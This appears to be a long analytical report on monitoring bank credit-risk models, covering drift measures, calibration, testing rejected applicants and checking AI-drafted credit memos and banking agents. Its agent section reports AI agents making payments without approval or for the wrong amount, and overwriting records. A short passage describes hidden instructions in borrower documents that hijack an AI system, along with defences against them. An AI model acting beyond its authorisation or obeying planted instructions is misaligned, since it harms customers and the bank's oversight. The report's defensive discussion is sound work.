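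By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. Solozobov mentions another industry convention that sets the alarm at 0.2. These levels have little statistical basis. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that the value chance alone can produce depends on the number of applicants and bands. With 100 applicants in ten equal bands, the index will exceed 0.1 about a third of the time even if nothing has changed. With 10,000 applicants, chance will rarely push it above 0.002, so a PSI of 0.05 reflects a real change that neither convention would flag.

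A strict statistical test has the opposite problem of flagging changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers were half men and half women when it built its model. If men later make up 50.5% of a sample of 100,000, a standard test finds a significant difference, but no lender would rebuild its model over it. The researchers suggest measuring the size of the change, for example by the overlap between the old and new distributions. Adding the smaller share in each of the four bands above gives an overlap of 85% (10 + 25 + 30 + 20).

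Banks need to run the check on each input as well as on the final score. If incomes rise while repayment records get worse, the two changes can offset each other and leave the scores stable. Banks also need to investigate any alarm on an input, because the measurement may have changed rather than the customers. For example, a new lender might look up everyone's credit record for a marketing campaign. A model that treats recent credit enquiries as a warning sign would then score the whole population as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

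The biggest weakness of the PSI is that it takes no account of outcomes. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans a year, and its model predicts the first year perfectly. In the second year the applicants look exactly the same, but they default twice as often:

| Score band | Share of loans in both years | Predicted default rate | Actual rate, year 1 | Actual rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 20% | 8% | 8% | 16% |
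| Higher risk | 30% | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Lower risk | 30% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Lowest risk | 20% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| All loans | 100% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 7.2% |

Every actual share equals its expected share, so the PSI is exactly zero while defaults have risen from 360 to 720.

Solozobov demonstrated the same problem on 1.37 million LendingClub loans. He tracked the scores, the inputs and two measures of the model's confidence. The measures of drift rose clearly when he artificially altered the inputs, but none of the measures moved when he altered only the relation between inputs and defaults. They could not have moved, because none of them uses outcomes, so a bank cannot solve the problem by adding more measures of the same type. The test also produced too many warnings, because ordinary changes in LendingClub's customers over the years pushed the combined warning score to its maximum in later periods.

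*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports both problems in a simulation outside banking. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 without a reliable drift signal. Some of the 22 inputs also set off alarms before any drift had begun. Some false alarms are expected when many inputs are tested at once. If each of 22 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 68%.

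### Ranking and calibration

Once the bank knows which borrowers defaulted, it can use the AUC to check whether the model still ranks them as riskier than those who repaid. A falling AUC means the model is getting worse at telling the two groups apart, perhaps because an input no longer predicts repayment well.

But ranking only puts loans in order of risk. In the example above, the riskiest band still has the most defaults in the second year and the safest band the fewest, and the AUC is about 0.69 in both years. Yet the lender is losing money on the riskiest band, which makes up a fifth of its loans. With the earlier figures of a €600 gain on a good loan and a €6,000 loss on a default, that band should have earned €72 a loan on average. At a default rate of 16%, it loses €456 a loan, or €912,000 on 2,000 loans.

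Calibration checks compare predicted and actual default rates. If a model predicts 360 defaults and 720 occur, the model is almost certainly wrong, because chance would usually shift the total by no more than about 37 if defaults are independent. Analysts also check each score band, since a model can predict too many defaults in the safe bands and too few in the risky ones, and these errors can cancel out in the total.

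Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, found this pattern in real loans. They trained three types of model on LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016, when the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models still ranked loans by risk as well as before, and the best model's AUC was 0.65 on the 2013 loans and 0.66 on the 2016 loans. But the predicted default rates were wrong by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points.

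The researchers removed most of the error with a simple correction. They shifted all the predictions by the same amount (on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses) so that the average matched the actual default rate, which reduced the average error by 64% to 93%. This suggests that a bank should consider adjusting the level of its predictions before paying to rebuild the model. However, the researchers could calculate the shift only because they already knew the 2016 outcomes, which a bank would still be waiting for.

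They also could not establish why the default rate had risen, because the data include only finished loans, whether repaid or defaulted. Defaulted loans can finish sooner than loans repaid over their full term, so the 2016 figure may partly reflect which loans had finished when the data were collected. Banks face the same problem when they compare a recent year's loans with an older year's, unless they compare them at the same age.

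A bank can also get an earlier warning by comparing loans of the same age. Lenders usually define default as three missed payments, so a new loan can't default for at least three months, but a borrower can miss the first payment after one month. If 2% of last year's borrowers missed their first payment and 4% of this year's did, the bank has good reason to tighten its lending without waiting for the twelve-month result. The warning is reliable only if the link between early missed payments and later default is stable, and a payment holiday like those of the pandemic would break that link.

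Some software is meant to avoid the wait by estimating a model's current accuracy from the model's own predictions. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that this works only while the model remains well calibrated. In the example above, the model's predictions still average 3.6% in the second year, so an estimate based on them would also be 3.6%. The paper finds that such methods typically overestimate performance when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, which is when a bank most needs the warning.

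### Results by segment

Overall calibration would not have revealed that the model underestimated defaults among the delivery workers described earlier. Chance can easily move a total of 600 expected defaults by 47 in either direction, so the actual total of 636 looked normal. Among the delivery workers, chance would rarely produce more than 19 defaults, but there were 48.

Knowing which group to separate is difficult. Banks commonly divide their results by product, region, income and sales channel, but if the application form records delivery workers only as "employed", the bank cannot separate their results. Du Pisanie and colleagues similarly note that stability checks cannot identify factors outside the model. The bank can use complaints, loan officers' notes and industry news to find groups worth checking, and may then have to collect the missing information.

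Dividing the data more finely does not always help. Suppose a bank splits 8,000 loans into 200 groups of 40, each with a true default rate of 3%. The average group will have about one default. By chance alone, one or two groups will have five or more, a rate of at least 12.5%, and will look as bad as the delivery workers did. Analysts can check for this by searching for suspicious groups in one set of loans and testing them on another. A group that was only unlucky will usually have a normal default rate in the second set.

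It may take several years of loans to judge how well a model works for a small group of borrowers. The bank can instead act on weaker evidence, for example by sending the group's applications to a loan officer while the data build up. That makes more sense for large business loans, where one mistake is expensive, than for small personal ones.

### Comparison with a second model

A second model can immediately check each case. Many banks keep a challenger model that scores the same applications as the main model but doesn't decide them. Staff examine the cases where the two models' results conflict. Payment companies do this too. According to Solozobov, Adyen runs "ghost" models in the background to look for differences from the model in use.

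The 500 rejected applicants from the previous section show when this works. The model predicted a default rate of 20% for them, but the true rate is 6%. A second model trained on the same approved loans with the same inputs will probably make a similar mistake, so the two models will agree. But if the second model uses different information, such as the regularity of payments into the applicant's bank account, it might predict 7%. The disagreement does not prove which model is right, but it narrows the bank's search to 500 of 10,000 applications.

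Agreement between models is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued in April 2026, advises banks to consider the combined risk of models that depend on common data, assumptions or methods. For example, two models from different suppliers may look independent but rely on data from the same credit bureau.

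A bank can also compare its model with a new one trained on recent loans. If the new model does much better on the same test cases, the relation between inputs and default has probably changed. Shoeibi and colleagues did this for the 2016 loans and found that the newer models improved the AUC by less than 0.02, which suggests that the relation had not changed much.

They then tested how large a change the comparison could detect. They altered some of the recorded outcomes by a fixed rule, which changed the relation between inputs and default, and repeated the comparison. When they altered 4.6% of the outcomes, the gap between the old and new models did not grow enough to pass their detection limit. When they altered 9.2%, the gap clearly passed the limit for only one of the three types of model. The comparison could therefore miss a fairly serious change. Few monitoring reports state the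 smallest problem that the monitoring could have detected, but a bank can estimate this by adding known errors to a copy of its data.

### Lending to a random sample of rejected applicants

Every check that uses loan outcomes misses rejected applicants, because the bank has no repayment records for them. A second model can flag applicants who may have been wrongly rejected, but only repayment can confirm it. One way to get that evidence is to approve a small, random sample of applicants the model would reject.

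Suppose the bank lends to 100 of the 500 applicants. If the model is right, 20 will default, and the bank will lose an average of €720 a loan, or €72,000 in total. If the true default rate is 6%, about 6 will default, and the bank could then be 95% confident that the true rate was between about 3% and 13%. That range excludes the model's 20% but includes the break-even rate of 9.1%, so the bank would know that the model was wrong, but not that lending to the group was profitable. With 300 loans and 18 defaults, the range would narrow to between about 4% and 9%, but if the model had been right, the larger test would have cost €216,000.

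The discovery would add €102,000 a year in profit if the bank then approved the whole group every year. But the bank does not know in advance for which groups the model's estimates are wrong. If it tested ten groups like this one and the estimates were right for nine of them, the total loss would be about €628,000, and the extra profit from the one discovery would take more than six years to cover it.

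Other designs cost less. The bank can test only groups where a second model disagrees with the first. It can choose applicants just above the lending threshold, where a predicted default rate of 12% implies an average loss of €192 a loan instead of €720, though the bank learns nothing about applicants further from it. Or it can lend €1,000 instead of €10,000, which puts a tenth of the money at risk. But a smaller loan is easier to repay, so the result may not apply to the larger one.

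In Monedo's experiment in Spain, 1,967 random approvals produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. If the loans averaged $375 and the lender lost half of each bad one, the extra loss was about $100,000. Few lenders appear to have run such an experiment, or at least to have shared the results. Kozodoi and colleagues knew of only one other group of researchers with similar data.

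The ethical objection is that the bank would be lending to people it expects to have trouble repaying. In the ten-group example, 186 borrowers would default and could face debt collection and a damaged credit record, partly so that the bank could improve its model. Consumer law in many countries also requires lenders to check that a borrower can afford a loan, and this duty still applies when the bank lends to collect data.

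The current policy also harms people, because it refuses credit to 470 people in the misjudged group who would have repaid. Without a test, the bank may refuse similar people indefinitely. The case for random approvals is strongest when every applicant has passed a separate affordability check, the loans are small, and the bank has agreed in advance to treat borrowers who fall behind leniently. It is weakest for loans secured on a person's home.

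Some banks can learn about rejected applicants without lending to them. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of US consumer credit, used credit reports to track how both approved and rejected applicants repaid other debts. This method can cover thousands of people. However, someone who keeps up with a credit card might not have kept up with a larger loan, and applicants with no other debts have no repayments to track. The method works best as a first step for choosing which groups to study with a random test.

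### Reviewing cases the system did not flag

Fraud and money-laundering systems have a similar gap. Investigators examine the alerts, so the bank learns how many were false, but nobody examines the transactions that produced no alert unless a customer complains or the police call. Below-threshold testing fills this gap by having people review a sample of the transactions that the system did not flag.

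If investigators review 300 randomly chosen unflagged transactions and find nothing wrong, the bank can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all unflagged transactions should have been flagged, as with the 300 hotel loans without a default. A million unflagged transactions could still include up to about 10,000 misses.

A larger sample lowers the upper limit on the error rate, so 3,000 clean cases would bring it to about 0.1%, or 1,000 misses in a million cases. At 20 minutes a case, reviewing 300 cases takes 100 hours and reviewing 3,000 takes 1,000 hours. These limits also assume that investigators recognise every suspicious case they see. If they notice only half, the error rate could be as high as about 2% even when a sample of 300 looks clean. A bank can measure how many they notice by mixing known suspicious cases into the sample.

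Reviewers can find more missed cases by sampling where misses are likely. For example, a million unflagged transactions might include 500 suspicious ones, 400 of them among the 20,000 that scored just below the threshold for flagging. A random sample of 300 from the whole million would have only a 14% chance of containing a suspicious case. A random sample of 300 from just below the threshold would contain about six, and the bank could then consider lowering the threshold.

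But this sample would miss the other 100, which the system scored as safe. They may involve a method of laundering that the system was never designed to recognise, so they could be the more serious failure. A bank therefore needs some random sampling as well, even though most of it will find nothing. Samples chosen for their risk also cannot give an error rate for all transactions. US examiners, for instance, choose accounts to test partly by looking for weaknesses in a bank's monitoring, according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual from the FFIEC, the council that sets common standards for bank examinations. That is a sensible way to find problems, but the results would exaggerate how common they are.

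TD Bank knew about below-threshold testing but had effectively ended it by the start of 2018, because of limited resources and competing priorities. In February 2018, another US bank reached a settlement with prosecutors, partly because it had given up this kind of test. A senior TD Bank executive assured an internal committee that her own bank looked below the threshold of each of its rules for activity it should have reported. The Department of Justice found that from 2018 to 2022, TD Bank tested the threshold of only one of its roughly 40 rules.

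The committee could have learned this by asking for a list of the rules and the date each was last tested. Such a list matters even more at a bank that formally checks only models, because the Federal Reserve's guidance does not count simple fixed rules as models. Even a full set of threshold tests would have missed the bank's largest gap, because the excluded payments had no score to compare with a threshold. Reviewers could have found them only by sampling from the bank's ledger instead of the monitoring system.

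## Checking generative AI and AI agents in risk work

A bank can test a credit score against loan outcomes, but those outcomes cannot show which statements in a credit memo were wrong, and they come too late to stop an AI agent from making a mistaken payment. The bank therefore has to check each AI-generated draft against its sources and each agent action against what someone authorised.

Some banks already use AI agents in lending. DBS, a Singapore bank, has agents that draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026).

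### From the loan file to the recommendation

Suppose a furniture maker asks its bank to renew a €5 million loan. The file holds 40 documents, including accounts, letters, the loan contract and two amendments. The bank's drafting tool uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text. The tool first searches the file for relevant passages, and the model then writes the memo from what the search returns.

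The first errors can occur during this search. The original contract limits the company's debt to 3.5 times its annual earnings. The second amendment lowered the limit to 3.0, but the search misses it because it is a poor scan. The search also misses a letter in which the company's largest customer, which accounts for 30% of sales, says it will stop ordering in June.

Next, the model extracts figures from the passages. If the accounts lack a number that the memo template asks for, the model may invent a plausible one. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured factual errors in similar documents. Four AI systems wrote 1,440 memos on 30 listed companies: GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash in August 2026. Software split the memos into 77,272 statements and compared each one with the company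 documents that the AI system had received.

The documents contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the statements, depending on the system. But the average memo contained between 48 and 63 statements, so 37% to 41% of memos had at least one contradicted statement. If errors were independent, an error rate of 1.3% would produce at least one error in 48% of memos with 50 statements. The actual share was lower because errors clustered, especially for GPT-5.5, whose faulty memos contained three errors on average.

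The researchers reviewed 200 of the contradictions by hand and confirmed 188. They give no results for their review of statements the software marked as correct, so the software may have missed some errors. The systems also had an easier task than a bank's tool would, because they received a tidy set of official documents and did not have to search for the right ones.

Many of the errors would look normal to a reader. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos found growth figures with the wrong sign, numbers from the wrong row of a table, and later events presented as established facts. Other memos confused operating cash flow with free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus what a company spends on investment.

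The model must then apply the covenants, the conditions in the loan contract that the borrower has to keep meeting. The furniture maker has debts of €12.8 million and annual earnings of €4 million, a debt-to-earnings ratio of 3.2. The memo's calculation that earnings could fall by 8.6% before a breach is correct under the old limit of 3.5. Under the real limit of 3.0, the company is already in breach and would have to cut its debt by €0.8 million to comply.

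Models can also misapply a covenant they have been given. In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) combined 143 real covenants with constructed company figures and asked 2,527 questions about them. Llama 3.3, an open model from December 2024, answered 94.6% of questions correctly when earnings could fall by 20% before a breach, but only 52.2% when the borrower was 1% to 5% past the limit. In the latter cases, the model usually noticed the breach but miscalculated its size.

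Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September 2026, answered 97.0% of all questions correctly. This may overstate its ability, because the researchers kept only covenants that Sonnet 5.5 and another model interpreted the same way, and used that shared interpretation as the correct answer. Most of the contracts were also more than 15 years old.

Finally, the model writes a summary and a recommendation. Management may have written that it expects to reduce debt if it can sell a warehouse, but the summary says only that it plans to reduce debt. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists such lost qualifiers among ten types of error in financial summaries. The memo recommends renewing the loan on the existing terms, which follows logically from everything above it.

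### What the memo leaves out

A loan officer who checks this memo against the passages it cites will find little to correct. The debt and earnings figures are right, and the ratio is below the limit in the original contract. But nothing in the memo would lead the officer to the amendment or the customer's letter. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) makes the general point that an omission leaves no text to inspect, so every statement in a summary can be supported while a decisive fact is missing.

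Like any summary, a memo also has to leave out most of its source. *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of hospital summaries, therefore assesses separately whether a fact belongs in the summary and whether it appears there. In the furniture maker's file, the letter belongs in the memo because the customer who sent it accounts for 30% of sales, but a similar letter from a customer with 1% of sales probably would not.

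Asking a second AI system whether anything is missing does not work well. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using 500 pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a single error. They measured how reliably each of eight AI checker setups scored the flawed note below the correct one, with 0.5 equal to chance. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

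The checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission, along with 6% of the correct notes. A loan file of 40 documents may be harder to check than the record of one medical consultation.

Sometimes a model omits a figure that is in the documents and writes that the company did not disclose it. In Luo and colleagues' test, the GPT-5.5 system did this 132 times. In a memo on the retailer Home Depot, it made this error in three sections for a sales growth figure of 0.8%. A reviewer can at least search the file for a figure that the memo describes as undisclosed.

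### Bias in lending recommendations

A recommendation can also depend on who the applicant is. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested this in July 2024 on five models that a bank can run on its own computers. They simulated 197 mortgage applicants and asked each model what interest rate to offer, changing only the applicant's race. In a further test, they replaced the applicant's race with their university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where fewer than 1% of students are Black.

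The table shows the average extra interest for the Black applicant, or the Howard graduate, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point):

| Model, tested July 2024 | Race and credit score only | Race and full finances | University and full finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
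| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

On the average loan of $285,000, a gap of 32 basis points costs about $912 in the first year. Cook and Kazinnik compare their results with an estimated gap of 6.5 basis points in human lending decisions after accounting for applicants' finances. Four of the five models produced a larger gap than this when given the applicant's full finances and race. The university results are harder to interpret because the two universities also differ in religion and location.

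With full finances, each model gave both versions of most applicants the same rate, so the average gap came from a minority of cases. The direction of the gap also depended on whether the question was about rates or approval. With only race and a credit score, Mistral set higher rates for Black applicants with low scores, but was also more confident about approving them. A bank that tested only approvals would have missed the higher rates.

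These models were more than two years old by late 2026, and newer tests often find bias in the other direction. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (October 2026), Chupilkin asked 18 models to rate applications for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100, with identical finances for every applicant. Across 5,760 ratings, Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white ones, women 0.53 higher than men, and people with a degree 1.54 higher than those without. Results varied by model, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated Black applicants lower than white ones.

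Small differences in ratings can change the decision for applicants near an approval threshold. White men without degrees received an average rating of 75.9, and Black women with degrees received 78.8. If a bank approved applications rated 77 or higher, applicants with those ratings would get opposite decisions despite having the same finances. But the study measured ratings, not loan decisions, and its prompt stated race and sex, which a real loan application might not.

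The two studies addressed different questions, so newer models alone may not explain the change in direction. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the design of a bias test can affect the result about as much as the applicant's race or sex. A bank therefore needs to test the exact prompt and answer format it uses in lending.

Bias can also enter before the recommendation, when a model interprets the documents. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on mortgage files. They added deposits that differed only in the sender's name and asked the models which could have come from abroad. The models picked 16% of the deposits from people with English names and 74% of those from people with non-English names. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro never picked a deposit from someone with an English name. Applicants who receive money from relatives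 with Arabic or Chinese names could face more questions about their deposits, even if the final decision treats them equally.

Reading a model's explanation is not enough to find such bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for influences on loan decisions that models did not mention in their reasoning. It found a preference for female applicants in five models, and for ethnic minority applicants in Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B, both from 2025. The bank therefore has to submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail and compare the results. Running each application five times takes 2,000 runs for 200 pairs, which software can do overnight.

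Correcting the bias is harder. Cook and Kazinnik doubted that prompt instructions would remove it, so they adjusted the models' internal calculations instead. This reduced the gaps by a third on average and by up to 70%. A bank can do this only with a model whose internal settings it can access.

### When an agent acts

Suppose the bank renews the loan after all, and an agent handles the next payout. It collects the latest accounts, checks the covenants, asks the company for a missing insurance certificate, requests a manager's approval and starts the payment. Errors can build up over these steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and errors are independent, it completes ten steps correctly 82% of the time and 30 steps only 55%. In practice, a later step may correct an earlier mistake or build on it. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on the work of junior investment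 bankers, found that small errors often spread until the whole result was unusable.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, October 2026) gives the most detailed evidence for banking. Rupawalla set 50 tasks at two simulated banks for four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon), and each model tried every task eight times. On tasks with a single instruction, the models fully succeeded in 34% to 55% of attempts. When a simulated colleague supplied information and changed the instructions along the way, they succeeded in 37% to 44%. Even after the right main decision, 30% of the single-instruction attempts left required actions incomplete.

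Rupawalla keeps the tasks private, so others cannot check them. GPT-6.1 Sol graded part of the work, including its own. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same attempts, and its grades matched GPT-6.1 Sol's on whether the task was complete in about 98% of them.

**Permissions** are limits that the bank's software enforces on what an agent can open, change or send. They are stronger than an instruction to wait for approval, which an agent can fail to follow. On nine tasks that required approval, agents carried out the financial action in 255 attempts and broke the approval rule in 41 of them, 31 times by acting without approval and ten times by using the wrong amount. Gemini once transferred $51,800 when the manager had authorised $43,650. Grok never broke the rule. Payment software that compared each transfer with the approved amount could have blocked all 41. Permissions slow the work, because a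 manager must approve each payment and staff must set the limits for each task.

Permissions do not stop an agent from making mistakes in the actions it is allowed to take. In one task, the agent had to refund a customer after deducting two fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, it deducted the fees from the refund and then charged them again. In another task, agents paid out exactly $40,000 but divided it wrongly among three people in 15 attempts, so a check of the total would have missed the error. The bank has to compare what each customer received with what they were owed.

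**Action logs** record every document an agent opens and every change it makes. The banking software should write the log, because an agent can damage the records it works on. In 31 of 32 attempts at an equipment loan task, the agent replaced an earlier review note and lost its statement that the supporting documents were already attached. Logs are cheap to store but slow to read, and they do not show what the agent should have done. Staff need a list of required actions to check them against, or they will miss unfinished work.

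**Hostile instructions** are a further risk when an agent reads documents from outside the bank. A borrower's business plan could contain a hidden sentence telling the AI system to describe the company as low risk or to send the file to an outside address. A language model receives both the bank's instructions and the document as text, and may follow instructions in the document instead of the bank's. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) mentions an attack disclosed in October 2025 that used malicious PDF files to extract data from language models.

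Banks can scan documents for hidden text, but an attacker may word an instruction so that it looks like ordinary content. A stronger defence is to prevent the agent that reads a borrower's documents from sending messages or starting payments. This limits the damage, but a hidden instruction could still distort the memo. Banks can test for that by planting harmless instructions in test documents and checking whether the system follows them.

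### Tracing figures to their sources

For a memo, the most direct check is to link every figure to the page it came from and have someone open that page. At two minutes a statement, a memo with 50 statements takes 100 minutes, which may use up much of the time that the AI saved. If the memo contains one error, checking only ten statements at random gives a 20% chance of finding it.

Software can match numbers more cheaply, but it is less reliable on text. *Evidence-Supported Credit Risk Report Generation Using News-Centric Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) compared expert and automatic reviews of AI-written credit reports on five smaller companies and found the automatic evaluator less sensitive to invented content than the experts.

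Covenants are better suited to software checks because they contain exact limits. Hall and Eiers trained a small model to turn each covenant into a formula once. Ordinary software then applies the formula to new accounts every quarter. Checks using the formulas caught 95.6% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's errors and at least 98% of the errors of six other models, but wrongly flagged about 5% of correct answers.

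To check the formulas themselves, the researchers had two separately trained versions of the model write each one. The two versions disagreed on 11 of the 143 covenants, which an analyst would then review. But 19 of the 132 formulas they agreed on were still wrong in some situations, mostly on or before the date a limit took effect.

Tracing can confirm that a figure matches its source, but the source itself may be the wrong one. In the furniture maker's memo, the limit of 3.5 comes from a page of the original contract, which is the wrong source, and a formula based on that page would repeat the mistake.

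### Retesting after vendor updates

Most banks rent their language models from a supplier that can change them, so a memo tool that worked well in March may work differently in April. *Silent Updates* (2026) calls such changes "silent updates" when they materially affect a system's behaviour and are not publicly disclosed. The supplier may keep the same model but change a safety filter or the rules for choosing which model answers a request. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) found that even changing the numerical precision of the calculations altered the results of some fairness tests on mortgage data.

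The remedy is for the bank to rerun a fixed set of test cases with known answers after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends doing this when the model, prompt, search method or document collection changes.

Staff need to compare the old and new versions' results case by case. Suppose the old version answers 180 of 200 questions correctly and the new one 184. The new version may have corrected 14 errors and made 10 new ones. If all ten concern covenants, the credit team is worse off despite the better average. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes earlier research that found this pattern of better averages and new individual errors.

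Newer models are not always better at a given task. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested how well models extract information from ten credit agreements. GPT-5 (August 2025) passed 113 of 130 checks, while GPT-5.2 (December 2025) passed 105. Chance could explain a gap of eight in such a small test, but a bank still has reason to run its own test. Two Claude 4.5 models (autumn 2025) returned no valid output for any of the agreements, which staff would notice at once.

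Most of the work is writing the correct answers. At an hour each, 200 cases take 200 hours, plus time to keep them current. Running each case more than once takes more computing but makes the comparison more reliable. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites an experiment in which a single run missed 42% of the cases whose results had reliably changed.

A fixed test set also misses types of problems that nobody included in it, and a bank cannot schedule a rerun around an update it does not know about. The bank can ask for a fixed model version and also run the tests weekly. The OCC, the US regulator of national banks, encourages banks to consider whether suppliers must notify them of material changes, according to the National Law Review (2026).

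### Repeated runs

A bank can check whether an AI system's answers are stable by having it write several memos from the same loan file. If three of five memos recommend approval and two recommend refusal, a loan officer should decide without relying on any of them.

Khatchadourian and Franco ran financial tasks 16 times under each set of conditions, with the models' randomness setting at zero. Two small models, Granite-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, gave identical answers every time. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from August 2025, gave identical answers in only 12.5% of runs. The researchers work for IBM, which makes Granite. Their measure counts any change of wording as a difference, but for a credit memo, comparing the figures, the covenant results and the recommendation is more useful.

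Repeated trials show how far an agent's average success rate can mislead. In Rupawalla's test, Gemini fully succeeded in 38.5% of attempts at single-instruction tasks, but completed none of the 25 tasks correctly all eight times. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best average, 55%, and completed eight of the tasks correctly every time. A bank that tried each task once would have approved the agent for some tasks it usually fails.

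Running a model five times takes about five times as much computing as running it once, and comparing the five memos won't reveal errors that the model makes every time. Toles and colleagues gave models the same question with two different sets of documents. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered incorrectly with the first set, it also answered incorrectly with the second 76% of the time, compared with 7% when its first answer was correct. Most of its errors therefore came from a consistent misunderstanding, which all five memos could repeat.

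### Reading the source file independently

To find omissions, a credit analyst has to read the file before seeing the memo, list the facts that could change the decision, and then check whether the memo includes them. For the furniture maker, the list would include the lower debt limit and the loss of the largest customer.

Reading 20 of a quarter's 400 files takes 60 hours at three hours a file. If one memo in ten omits a decisive fact, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one such memo. If the rate is one in fifty, the chance falls to 33%. The sample can therefore reveal a common fault in the drafting tool, but it will miss most of the memos with omissions. The bank may need an analyst to read every file for its largest loans.

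Analysts also overlook things, and a bank can see how often by having two of them read some of the same files. But neither analyst would find the customer's notice if the company had mentioned it to its relationship manager by phone and nobody had written it down.

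## When human review improves lending decisions

Human review improves lending decisions only when the mistakes it corrects would cost the bank more than the mistakes it adds. If a furniture maker gives a relationship manager bad news by phone that isn't in the loan file, the manager has good reason to reject an AI system's recommendation to renew the loan. But loan officers also reject sound recommendations, for example because they have a sales target or trust their own experience too much.

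Over-reliance means accepting an AI recommendation that is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Researchers often call the tendencies behind them automation bias and algorithm aversion. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and three loan officers each review all of them:

| Officer | Overrides | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Errors left |
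|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 100 | 30 | 70 | 90 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

A bank that counts only overrides would consider Officer B the most vigilant, even though Officer B leaves almost twice as many errors as the AI made.

### How readily professionals follow AI advice

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's research centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI. The participants were 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 from banking and the rest from human resources (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

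The "lending" was a trust game. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants and lent each one play money worth €4.30. The money tripled in value, and the applicants could return any amount of it. Each banking professional later saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to. The professional's pay depended on how much one of the chosen applicants had returned.

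About a third of the professionals chose without AI. The others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system ignored sex and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told these professionals which kind they had and warned those with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, as would happen if they followed the grade in one choice out of ten and picked at random in the rest. They followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either system, but on average they earned no more with AI than without it.

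The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), correctly reports that people were as likely to follow one system as the other. But it omits the 55% figure, so a reader could easily assume that people followed both most of the time. Gaudeul's team call the participants' behaviour algorithm aversion and say they did not observe automation bias.

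The AI's grades still affected which applicants succeeded. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. This preference disappeared when they used the fair system and became a preference for men when they used the generic one. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians. Human review therefore failed to remove the AI's bias, even though the reviewers gave its grades little weight.

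The experiment is better evidence of how people treat AI advice than of how they lend. Returning money in a game depends on generosity, while repaying a loan depends largely on income. The stakes were a few euros, and the professionals did not find out whether their choices had worked. In follow-up interviews, participants complained about this lack of feedback and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. A loan officer who later sees which borrowers default has a better chance of learning when to trust the AI.

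### What people know that the model does not

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 non-bank lenders, all of them suppliers that let their customers pay later. Credit2B, a credit information company, used a neural network to give them a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers received an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the limit. Staff at the other suppliers could still depart from the recommendation if company rules allowed it, so the experiment measured the effect of giving people more discretion.

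Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among their customers than in the control group. Random changes to credit limits would be unlikely to produce this result, which is evidence against the claim that lenders' overrides are generally no better than random.

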